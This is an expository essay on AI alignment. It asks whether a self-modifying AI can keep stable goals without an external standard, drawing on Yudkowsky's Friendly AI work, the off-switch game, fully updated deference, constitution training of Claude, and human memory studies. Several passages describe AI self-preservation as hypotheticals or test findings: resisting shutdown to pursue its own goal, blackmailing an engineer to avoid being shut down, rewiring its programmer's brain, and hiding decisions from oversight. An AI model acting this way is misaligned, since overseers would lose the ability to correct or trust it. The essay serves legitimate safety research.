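Yudkowsky meant the distinction to cover all of a mind's contents. An AI that confused its beliefs with the world might edit its belief about a hot stove to make the stove cool. It would then expect its sensors to report a cool stove, but they would report a hot one. The failed prediction would expose the confusion, unless the AI deceived itself further by editing the sensor reports too. GitHub's agents already treat their notes as guesses about something outside them, since each note is a claim about lines of code that the agent can open and read.

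Uncertainty about the goal also gives the AI a reason to keep learning. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current account of Friendliness, and the account has a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is an 81 per cent chance that the plan fits and the account is right. Doubt about the account makes no difference to most choices, because it affects every option equally, but it matters when an option would cut the AI off from further information. Suppose the AI can't decide between two accounts and has a 50 per cent chance of picking the right one alone, or 90 per cent if it asks the programmers. It can tell that asking is better before it knows their answer.

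An AI that treats its own contents as a guess about something outside also has a reason to help build safeguards against itself. If asked to assess another untested AI, it would probably recommend precautions, and Yudkowsky argues that it should recommend the same for itself. For example, it could help the programmers record readable summaries of its thoughts in storage that it cannot alter. If a later version went wrong and decided to hide something, the record would already contain that decision. This works only if the decision appears in the summaries, in a form people can recognise, before the AI finds a way to conceal it.

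### What the programmers' silence is worth

The AI has sensors to check its beliefs about stoves, but the nearest thing it has for beliefs about Friendliness is what the programmers tell it. Yudkowsky works through an example in which the AI is 90 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly and waits for the programmers' reaction. The AI imagines 100,000 possible situations, divided according to whether the plan is Friendly and what the programmers do.

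| Programmers' reaction | Plan is Friendly | Plan is not Friendly | Probability that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Disapprove | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Stay silent | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% before any reaction |

The AI starts with odds of 9:1 that a plan is Friendly. It believes that the programmers approve of 80 per cent of Friendly plans and 1 per cent of the others, so their approval multiplies the odds by 80, to 720:1. Disapproval is 9,000 times as likely if the plan is not Friendly, so it lowers the odds to 1:1,000. Either response leaves the AI nearly certain, even though it began with a firm opinion.

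Silence raises the probability that a plan is good, because the programmers comment on 91 per cent of bad plans but only 80 per cent of good ones. Yudkowsky calls this an unintended consequence. It could be dangerous in an AI that works faster than anybody can review. If the programmers were away and the AI counted three silences about the same plan as independent evidence, it would drift to 99 per cent confidence without anyone having looked at the plan.

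### When the signal becomes the goal

Yudkowsky uses a dialogue to show how easily such a system can fail. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects and tries to explain what the AI's goals should be, the AI concludes that its real goal must be to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain. The AI was supposed to treat the objection as evidence about its goal. Instead it made the programmer's satisfaction the goal, so the correcting signal is now correct by definition, as the list was before.

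Attaching probabilities to goals does not prevent this. If the numbers do nothing except rise or fall when certain events happen, they are only weights, even if the designers call them probabilities. The system will then try to cause the events that adjust the weights in its favor.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples suggests a way to distinguish evidence from a mere signal. The programmers of a traffic-control AI tell it, one vehicle at a time, that several thousand vehicles should each travel at 40 miles an hour. A falling refrigerator hits them before they can give an instruction for vehicle 4,145. If the right speed is whatever the programmers say, this vehicle has no right speed until they state one, and the AI has nothing to estimate. But thousands of similar statements make 40 a reasonable guess if those statements are evidence about something. If the programmers had said 39 with very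 little confidence, the AI could even have suspected a mistake.

An AI that treats the programmers' words as evidence must be able to think the programmers are wrong. It needs this ability to correct their mistakes, which was one of Yudkowsky's aims. But it can then also have reasons to disregard a correction, and some of those reasons may be bad.

### Trusting the programmers

The figures in the table are beliefs of the AI, and a self-modifying AI can change them. Suppose a faulty edit makes it believe that the programmers wrongly reject half of all Friendly plans, instead of one in 10,000. Their disapproval would then lower its confidence only from 90 to 83 per cent. If the AI came to expect the same reactions to good and bad plans, their disapproval would have no effect. The AI's current beliefs therefore determine how much weight it gives the programmers' words, even though those words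 come from outside it.

A young AI's trust in its programmers would also come from the programmers, who typed in that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky concedes that this circularity is real and irreducible but denies that it is fatal. The programmers' claim about their own reliability may still be true, and the AI can partly check it. If they claim 95 per cent confidence in each of a hundred statements, and 95 turn out to be true, they have described their reliability correctly. This check works for claims about sorting routines or the sky, but it helps much less with claims about Friendliness, because the AI has little besides the programmers' word to compare them with.

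This circularity also limits how far the programmers can get the AI to trust them. If the AI learns enough about human nature to think there is a 0.2 per cent chance that their whole outlook is biased, nothing they tell it can raise its confidence in them above 99.8 per cent, because untrustworthy programmers would also call themselves trustworthy. An honest mistake on one subject need not do much damage, because the AI can still use the methods they taught it for finding mistakes. A deliberate lie is worse, because the programmers might also have lied about those methods or anything else in the AI, including any line of its code.

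Yudkowsky hoped that an AI smarter than humans could survive such a discovery, and proposed rehearsing similar crises with it beforehand. But intelligence would help only if the AI still wanted to find out what Friendliness was. He accepts that the goal system as a whole has to judge each of its parts, including the part that decides how to treat the programmers' words. A core that "wants to be Friendly" remains after every correction, and an AI with that core could repair any number of errors elsewhere. External reference therefore deals well with mistakes in a mind's contents, but it doesn't protect the disposition to treat those contents as possibly mistaken. That disposition lasts only as long as the AI approves of it and no accident destroys it.

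### What the author thought later

Yudkowsky no longer stands by *Creating Friendly AI*. On his personal website, he asks readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which does not mention the book, describes how in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done. He decided that he had avoided changing his plans for six years and should have admitted that he wasn't ready to build anything. In both places he criticizes his early thinking in general, without giving a specific argument against external reference. In a forum thread called *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, readers report that he considers the book obsolete, though several still recommend it.

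One of them thought that a later essay had largely replaced it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) keeps an outside target but changes it to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. An AI with this target could use facts about the world and about Fred to correct what he says.

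The essay also distinguishes keeping a goal fixed while an AI modifies itself from choosing a goal worth keeping, and calls the first problem relatively straightforward in theory. The Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky helped describe nine years later, suggests that this was too optimistic.

### An off switch worth keeping

Other researchers later expressed uncertainty about goals mathematically. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to model an AI that learns its values. The AI can have a probability distribution over possible values and update it on new information, or it can be modeled as a series of agents, each using new information to decide its successor's values.

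Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the probabilistic approach to a robot that has thought of a plan. The plan is worth U to a person, and the robot wants to do what is best for that person but is unsure what U is. It can carry out the plan immediately and bypass the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the person then either lets it continue or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

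Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average according to the robot's beliefs, and π is the probability that the person would let a plan of value U go ahead. A rational person stops the plan exactly when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might help and might harm.

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its plan is good, and that the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −40 if it is bad (invented figures). If the robot acts immediately, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it waits, the person will stop the plan only if it is bad, so the robot expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone even though it is fairly confident, because the person's decision carries information about the plan. If the robot believed that the switch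 stopped good and bad plans equally often, it would never expect more than 5 from waiting.

People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model, people err less often when more is at stake. A simpler assumption, that the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans, is enough to show how much the robot's choice depends on its confidence. With the same values of 10 and −40, the robot should wait only if the person's error rate is below the figure in the table.

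| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Highest error rate at which it should wait |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 3.9% |
| 99.86%, as after one approval in Yudkowsky's example | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove in general that a robot that is certain about U defers only to somebody who never makes a mistake. They conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate amount of uncertainty about their objectives. But the game assumes that the robot's initial beliefs match the actual probabilities of U's possible values. A self-modifying robot that carelessly edited its confidence from 90 to 100 per cent would bypass anyone fallible and expect the best result from doing so.

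### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot can also become certain by learning, without an accident. *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to object to the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), it is a reply from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

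The objection concerns an AI that thinks one of three goals is right and that people know which one. It starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that it picked the wrong goal. It expects that if it lets them switch it off, they will pursue the right one reasonably well. That seems better than continuing, so at this point the AI defers, as its designers hoped.

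But the AI can do better by studying people until it knows which goal is right, then pursuing that goal itself more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from learning and then acting on what it learned.

If the designers make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, they remove its original reason for deferring to them, which was that people's actions tend to serve that goal. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve wouldn't make the AI defer either, because it would average over its remaining doubts and behave as if it had a single fixed goal. For example, an AI that will never know whether paperclips or staples are valuable can fill half the universe with each, which by its own estimate will probably beat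 anything people would do.

Deference can end without harm. If an AI's starting assumptions would lead it from the available evidence to the right goal, it would eventually need no correction, and *Problem of fully updated deference* grants that having such assumptions would largely solve the problem of building a safe superintelligence. The danger is that the assumptions are wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but isn't quite sure what that color is. Such an AI could be eager to learn about colors, yet treat nothing people did as evidence against making paperclips. It would resist its designers' attempts to change the assumptions behind this reasoning, just as an AI with fixed goals resists changes to them.

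This objection has less force against beliefs about ordinary facts. A forecaster who has learned all they can from a barometer about tomorrow's weather can safely ignore it for the rest of today, because tomorrow's weather will still show whether the forecast was right. An AI's assumptions about how people's behavior reveals what is good for them are harder to test, because the AI could predict everything people do and still be wrong about what they have reason to want.

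People might also know a fact about the world that the AI doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can justify an off switch even if the AI knows exactly what people value. The justification lasts only while people know something relevant that the AI doesn't.

To keep deferring to people after it has taken all the evidence into account, including the evidence that they think it is wrong, an AI would have to believe that its reasoning about the right goal will still go wrong. Christensen's pilot also distrusts her own reasoning, but only until she has lowered her confidence to allow for the altitude. An AI that learned of a particular flaw in its reasoning could likewise correct for it and trust itself again. *Problem of fully updated deference* compares the problem to a puzzle in decision theory but offers no solution. In the puzzle, Death, an excellent predictor,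 tells a traveller that whichever of two cities they choose will turn out to be the fatal one.

### A standard in writing

A mind's outside standard can also be a document. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a text that sets out how Claude should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several kinds of training on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. A larger set of those examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. A different set, one twenty-eighth the size of the larger one, achieved the same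 rate. It showed Claude advising users on their own dilemmas, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Training a model only to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. The constitution is an external standard during this training because the model's beliefs do not determine what the document contains, although Claude's own judgement decided which answers fitted it. After training, what the model has learned from the document is part of its own contents, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without internalising it.

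## How people stay stable, and how far the comparison reaches

People also absorb rules from parents, teachers and books, without keeping a protected original in their heads. Set out as an argument, the reply from human minds is:

1. People have no fixed copy of their beliefs.
2. Most people's minds stay stable for decades.
3. So a mind can stay stable without a fixed copy.
4. A self-modifying AI is like people in the respects that matter, so it doesn't need one either.

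Even if all of this is true, it shows only that an AI can do without a fixed copy. A fixed copy is one kind of external standard, and people have others, because events and other people show them every day that they are wrong about something. Showing that current beliefs are enough would require cases in which people stayed stable without such correction. People trust their own later thinking more easily than formal systems can, but a mind whose beliefs are drifting might trust itself just as easily.

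There is good evidence for premise 2. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study from 1990 in which party allegiance held steady over almost four decades. But people usually spend those decades among friends and newspapers that reinforce their views. Stability also doesn't make their beliefs true, since lifelong supporters of opposing parties can't both be right where the parties disagree about facts.

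### Neurons that change their roles

Some of the best evidence for premise 1 comes from mice. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues trained five mice to run through a T-shaped virtual maze. The walls at the start were black or white, and the color indicated which way to turn at the end for a reward. The trained mice kept choosing correctly for weeks. Over about a month, the researchers tracked individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. The mice needed this area for the task. When the researchers suppressed it in a separate group, correct turns fell from about 85 per cent to just above chance.

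A neuron that fired at one place in the maze might later fire somewhere else or stop responding to the maze. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had been closely related to the mouse's behavior was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. Only about 7 per cent of neurons kept it reliably. Yet on every day, the neurons as a group still covered the whole maze. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

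The mice performed steadily partly because only about 5 per cent of the neurons switched from firing more before one turn to firing more before the other. A neuron might also stop distinguishing left from right while another started to. Driscoll and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that predicts the turn from the neurons' activity, on one day's recordings and tested it on later ones. Its predictions stayed better than chance but got worse with time. The researchers conclude that whatever part of the brain reads these neurons would probably have to adjust to do better than the decoder.

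Outside correction may have helped the mice adjust, because every correct turn earned a reward. They were nearly perfect on the first few runs of each day, so they weren't relearning the task each morning. But a small correction every day could be enough to keep up with a slow drift in which neurons were involved. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that a mouse could lose an association that it didn't practice. Their experiment therefore shows that behavior can stay stable without a fixed set of neurons, but it doesn't show that the mice could have done without rewards.

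It is also unclear how much of the brain's stored content changes when neurons drift. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that much of the drift comes from changes in how easily neurons fire, while the connections between them stay the same. In their simulations, a single decoder trained on data from many days needed no further adjustment to perform nearly as well as possible. If they are right, the connections could be something like the fixed copy that premise 1 rules out. Researchers also disagree about how much of the drift reflects the animal's behavior. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that changes in behavior do not explain it, while *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in what they see.

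### A neuron that learns from its own output

Could a brain keep reading drifting neurons correctly if nothing told it about its mistakes? Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, simulate a neuron that receives signals from 100 others. Each of the 100 responds most strongly at some place on a track, and the reading neuron has learned to fire at one place, say the halfway point. The simulated repair works like this:

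1. A few of the 100 inputs start responding to different places. The rest still respond as before, so the reading neuron still fires at the halfway point, but more weakly.
2. The neuron has a normal range of activity, and falling below it sets off a correction. Biologists call such self-regulation homeostasis.
3. The correction strengthens the connections from inputs that are active when the reading neuron fires. This is Hebbian learning, often summed up as "cells that fire together wire together". Some of the strengthened inputs have only recently begun to respond to the halfway point.
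4. The reading neuron returns to its normal activity, and it now relies partly on the new inputs. When more of the old ones change, the new ones keep it firing in the right place.

The neuron's own output is the teaching signal, because its firing at the halfway point determines which inputs it will rely on there. In the simulation, it kept firing there while all 100 inputs changed twice, just as Neurath's sailors stay afloat while they rebuild their boat.

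The third step is essential. In another simulation, the neuron only became more sensitive to all its inputs whenever its activity fell. Its activity returned to normal, but after enough inputs had changed, it fired at a new, random place. Nothing had gone wrong with its level of activity, which was all it regulated.

Even the full procedure eventually fails. Hebbian learning favors places where the inputs vary most, so over time a group of reading neurons bunches up around a few of these places. Making the neurons compete spreads them out again, but then they can swap places. The most durable version adds connections among the reading neurons that store which of them normally fire together. These connections serve as a stable internal model, so when one neuron's activity doesn't fit the pattern, the others correct it.

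Rule and O'Leary matched their simulation to the drift in three of Driscoll and colleagues' mice and assumed one repair a day. The spare inputs alone kept the reading neurons approximately stable for about 10 days. Self-teaching extended this to a few months, and the internal model extended it to over a year. These estimates come from a simulation, and Rule and O'Leary say a rigorous test would need new experiments.

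The longest of these estimates supports the reply least, because Rule and O'Leary hold the internal model's connections fixed after the initial training. They have some reason to do this, since other studies have found fairly stable activity in parts of the brain such as the motor cortex. But if a brain stays stable for a year this way, it has a fixed part, and premise 1 is at best half true.

The simulated neurons also get more from the outside than "no external feedback" suggests. They receive no error signal, but their inputs always carry information about where the animal really is, although the neurons have to keep relearning how to interpret it. Each repair also covers every place on the track. A mind that received nothing from outside would be much worse off.

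Even the internal model can't stop one kind of drift. On a circular track, every neuron's preferred place can slowly shift round by the same amount. Each neuron keeps the same neighbours and fires in the same combinations, so the model has no error to correct. This doesn't happen in a T-shaped maze, where no such shift would preserve all the relationships. The circular track is a simple example of the isolation objection to coherentism, since the neurons' preferred places remain consistent with one another but no longer match the track.

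Repair can also interfere with learning. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* points out that when the signals reaching a brain circuit change, the cause may be in the world or in the brain itself. If the circuit treats every change as drift in the brain, it will never learn that a maze is different. But it also has to recognize drift, or it will mistake the brain's own faults for changes in the world.

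In a University of Cambridge statement about the self-healing study, O'Leary says that the brain "manifestly" learns continually without corrupting what it learned before, which AI researchers have not yet managed to imitate. Driscoll and colleagues found some support for this when they taught two of their mice new wall patterns. The mice still performed well on the old patterns, and their neurons drifted from day to day at about the usual rate. But few experiments have directly tested how new learning affects drift, according to *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025). "Manifestly" is also too strong for people's beliefs about their own opinions, because experimenters can corrupt those beliefs in a few minutes.

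### Defending answers one never gave

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of these switches. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, interviews afterwards suggested that people had missed the switches rather than been afraid to mention them.

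People often fail to notice changes to their stated moral and political opinions, though these ought to be harder to change than preferences between strangers' faces, on which little depends. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of each person's answers on a survey of moral opinions, and 69 per cent of people missed at least one reversal. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. In a similar experiment during a Swedish election campaign, reported by Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, people detected at most 22 per cent of the altered replies.

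Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last. Their volunteers used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Volunteers could correct an answer at any time by pressing a button. Half only had to read out their position, and the other half also had to explain it. Everyone rated the same policies again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

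| | First experiment (140 people) | Second experiment (232 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted as their own | 52% | 50% |
| Accepted answers: on the opposite side from the original after a few minutes | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted answers: on the opposite side after a week | 41% | 47% |
| Corrected answers: on the opposite side after a week | 10% | 8% |
| Unaltered answers: on the opposite side after a week | 12% | 17% |

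The figures of 41 and 47 per cent overstate the effect of the false record. People mostly accepted changes to opinions they had been less sure of, and some of those opinions might have changed anyway. Because the tablet altered answers at random, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, accepted or not, with the unaltered ones. After a week, about 26 per cent of altered answers in the first experiment were on the opposite side, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered ones. In the second, it was 27 per cent compared with 17. So the false record reversed about one altered opinion in seven in the first experiment and one in ten in the second, which is still a large effect for a few minutes with a tablet.

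The opinions of people who accepted the false answers moved about 17 points further towards them than the opinions of people who corrected them, and giving reasons for the false answers added roughly another 10 points. This is a problem for the idea that current beliefs can serve as a standard. These volunteers consulted their other beliefs, but used them to support the false answer, and apparently had plenty that could support either side.

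Other results fit the reply better. Volunteers caught about half the changes without being told that anything was wrong, and did best on opinions they held confidently. In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning also caught more. The changed opinions that volunteers accepted moved partway back within a week, before anyone revealed the trick. Either their other beliefs or a week of ordinary life may have caused this, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

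Studies also differ in the effects they find. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in how people intended to vote. People were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original apparently survived. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

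A false record can also damage the memory that might have exposed it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had missed alterations to their answers later tried to remember what they had originally said. Their memories shifted towards the false version for 68 per cent of the altered answers, while they misremembered only 19 per cent of the unaltered ones. Once a person's memory matched the false record, comparing the two would not have revealed the alteration.

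Choice blindness doesn't straightforwardly support the worry either. The volunteers got the false answers from a written record, which is normally a better guide than memory to what someone said five minutes ago. They did what advocates of an external standard recommend, but the record they relied on had been falsified.

### Where repeated recall ends up

Memories can drift without an experimenter interfering. Someone who often recalls the same event may be remembering the last time they recalled it. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied a similar process in 1932 by having people reproduce stories and drawings from memory, each starting from the previous person's version.

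In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed such a chain in which every learner is a Bayesian with the same prior. Each learner receives data from the previous one, works out how probable each hypothesis is, and adopts one at random according to those probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as long as the data never completely settle which hypothesis is right, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis tends towards its prior probability as the chain grows, whichever hypothesis the first learner held.

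Suppose singers learn a song from one another (the numbers are invented). Each singer starts out 90 per cent sure that songs of this kind end on a low note, and mishears the ending one time in five. The first singer ends on a high note. By Bayes's theorem, the second singer gives a high ending a probability of 31 per cent after hearing it correctly, or 3 per cent after mishearing it. If each singer then chooses an ending with the probability they give it, the second has a 25 per cent chance of singing the high note, the third 13 per cent and the fourth 10 per cent. The chance then stays at 10 per cent, the probability each singer gave a high ending before hearing the song.

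It stays there because the prior reproduces itself. If singers already choose each ending h as often as the prior P(h) says, the next singer will hear each performance d with exactly the probability P(d) that the prior predicts. Averaging over what that singer might hear gives

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h).

Better hearing delays this but doesn't prevent it. If singers misheard only one ending in a hundred, the high note would have a 40 per cent chance after ten more singers and 10 per cent after fifty. Each singer is still reasoning well, because leaning towards the prior gives the best guess from a single hearing. The damage happens because singers pass on their conclusions instead of their evidence. If they had just repeated what they thought they heard, the high note would still have a 91 per cent chance after ten. But the prior helps preserve a typical song. A low ending would have a 90 per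 cent chance after fifty singers, compared with 68 per cent under plain repetition.

This drift has a direction, unlike the random loss of variety in Zenil's models. It is also stable, in that the probabilities stop changing, but the stability comes entirely from what the singers assumed before they heard anything. Suppose a quarter of them, chosen at random, learned from a recording of the first performance. If singers misheard one ending in a hundred, the high note would keep a 72 per cent chance indefinitely. If they misheard one in five, it would keep only 14 per cent, because even the singers with the recording would usually follow their prior.

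Jing Xu and Griffiths tested the theory in 2010, in four experiments with simple stimuli. In one, people first learned how wide the fish from an imaginary fish farm usually were. They then saw a fish and reproduced its width from memory, and each person's reproduction became the fish that the next person saw. Along the chain, the widths moved towards what people had learned to expect.

Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott studied something closer to a single mind working on its own output. In 2017 they had people tap back a random rhythm, then tap back their own tapping, and so on. Within a few rounds, people settled on rhythms with simple ratios between the beats, though listeners in the United States favored partly different ratios from the Tsimane' people of Bolivia. In 2024 Jacoby and other colleagues extended this work to 39 groups in 15 countries and found simple ratios in every group, but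 their importance varied from group to group. People's priors about rhythm thus depend partly on the music around them, an outside influence that began long before the experiment.

### Reflection and addiction

Besides recalling things, people ask whether they have the right beliefs and values, and the reply might appeal to this ability to reflect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that where reflection leads depends on where a person starts. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI will repair whatever it currently considers a flaw, and that people do the same. Natural selection built human brains to spread genes, but hardly anyone who reflects on this decides to spend their life donating to sperm or egg banks. People would rather love a few children, and they judge by that preference.

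Small accidents can also change where reflection leads. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention people they know who trace their whole outlook to a thought they had one day when they were about six. If something had interrupted them that day, the thought might not have come back later.

Yudkowsky and Soares give drug addiction as an example of reflection failing, and call it "a spiral of self-reinforcing self-modifications". Taking the drug changes what a person wants, which makes them more likely to take it again, and some people end up unable or unwilling to turn back. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many more people would go wrong if they could edit their own brains.

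Addiction often leaves a person's judgement intact. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and also wants not to crave it. The drug has changed one part of this person's mind, but the person still recognises the change as damage. Many people recover from addiction, so current values can correct even a very strong motive that has gone wrong.

This is a fair answer to the claim that a mind always follows its strongest desire, but it relies on the drug being unable to change everything in the mind. If addicts could edit their brains directly, they could end the conflict by deleting the wish to quit, and afterwards they would endorse the craving. Recovery also often involves outside help. People who expect their resolve to weaken may give someone else control of their money, or join a group that will notice if they stop coming, so that they have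 a standard that stays the same when their desires change.

### What a self-editing machine would lack

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because several things that may keep people stable would be missing in a machine that could rewrite itself freely. People can't directly edit most of their own minds. Someone who decides to believe that they locked the door still remembers the keys on the kitchen table, and that memory could expose the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that today's AIs can't rebuild themselves at will either, since they understand their own weights no better than people understand their neurons. In this respect, today's AIs are more like people than like a machine that could rewrite itself freely, but that is no reason to expect them to stay that way.

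People also change little between corrections from the world. Rule and O'Leary's simulations suggest that this ratio of change to correction matters more than the speed of change itself. One version with a stable internal model worked well when about 5 per cent of the inputs' code changed between repairs, but broke down at roughly a quarter. A machine could change a thousand times faster than a brain and be no less stable if its checks also ran a thousand times faster. That is possible when the check is a proof checker or a game of chess, but not when it is a crop trial or a conversation with the machine's programmers.

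The senses and the body correct people whether or not they want it. Someone who believes a hot stove is cool will find out by touching it, and can't switch off the pain by deciding to distrust it. During dreams, when little reaches the mind from outside, people accept absurd things they reject soon after waking. The missing input may be part of the reason, though the sleeping brain also works differently in other ways. A self-modifying AI might have far better sensors than people, but it could also rewrite how it responds to them.

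Much of the rest of a person's stability comes from other people, who laugh at a strange idea, ask for evidence or remember what somebody said last year. This correction is far from reliable, because a community can share a prior or a mistake. But one person can't easily rewrite a whole community's memory, whereas an AI that gave all its copies the same update would also change the copies that might otherwise have corrected it.

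Some of the differences favor the AI. Strandberg and colleagues' volunteers could not ask themselves what they had thought five minutes earlier. An AI could save an exact copy of itself before each change and later put the same question to both versions. But a saved copy that the AI could not alter would be an external standard.

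## Language models that learn from or rewrite themselves

Researchers routinely have a language model answer thousands of questions, retrain it on those answers and count how many were right, which nobody can do with a person. These experiments come closest to testing whether a system's current beliefs can serve as a standard, provided one keeps track of where the corrections came from.

### Training a model on its own consistency

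In 2022, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained language models on texts by simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs. The models' beliefs in effect followed the majority view on each sentence, and majority views can contradict each other. Suppose one author ranks three towns A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. When Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own output, the models' beliefs became less contradictory. This suggests that a model can make its own beliefs more consistent, at least in an artificial world.

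Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried something similar on ordinary tasks. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It also needs a set of examples without labels, such as solutions to school maths problems that may or may not be correct. The method looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

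U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To get P(D), the model sees all the labels except one, gives a probability to the missing one, and repeats this for every label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled correct, and α sets how much predictability counts against them. The search works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
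2. Pick another example and have the model label it in the light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, relabel the pair in whichever consistent way scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search goes on.

The search may also revisit an example it has already labeled, so it can correct earlier mistakes. After the search ends, Wen and colleagues train the model on the labels.

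One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The ban on contradictions leaves four ways to label these claims. Two are mixed, such as favoring honesty and cheating, so the labels for one pair of claims are hard to predict from the labels for the other. Of the remaining two, one favors honesty and correct code, and the other favors lying and cheating. Both follow a single pattern, so they are equally coherent in the everyday sense. The model assigns a higher probability to the one favoring honesty and correct code because it has learned from text what "harmless" means.

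The table compares models trained on labels they produced themselves with models trained on labels from elsewhere.

| What the model must judge | Source of the other labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a maths solution is correct | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Whether an answer repeats a common misconception | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
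| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | People | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the first three tasks, the same models often did no better than guessing when they answered without examples. People were right about 60 per cent of the time on the blog task. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a leak, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the search again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

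When all the initial labels were wrong, the search's accuracy fell only moderately, because the method corrected many of them later. But when it began with random labels for every example, it often got stuck. A mind with a few false beliefs might therefore repair them by checking them against the rest, but the experiment suggests this is much less likely to work if most of its beliefs are corrupted.

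### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the better one contained the word "sun". The model's only instruction was to pick the better poem. Its labels were no more accurate than guesses, since nothing it had learned connected good poetry with the sun, and a person given the same instruction would have done no better.

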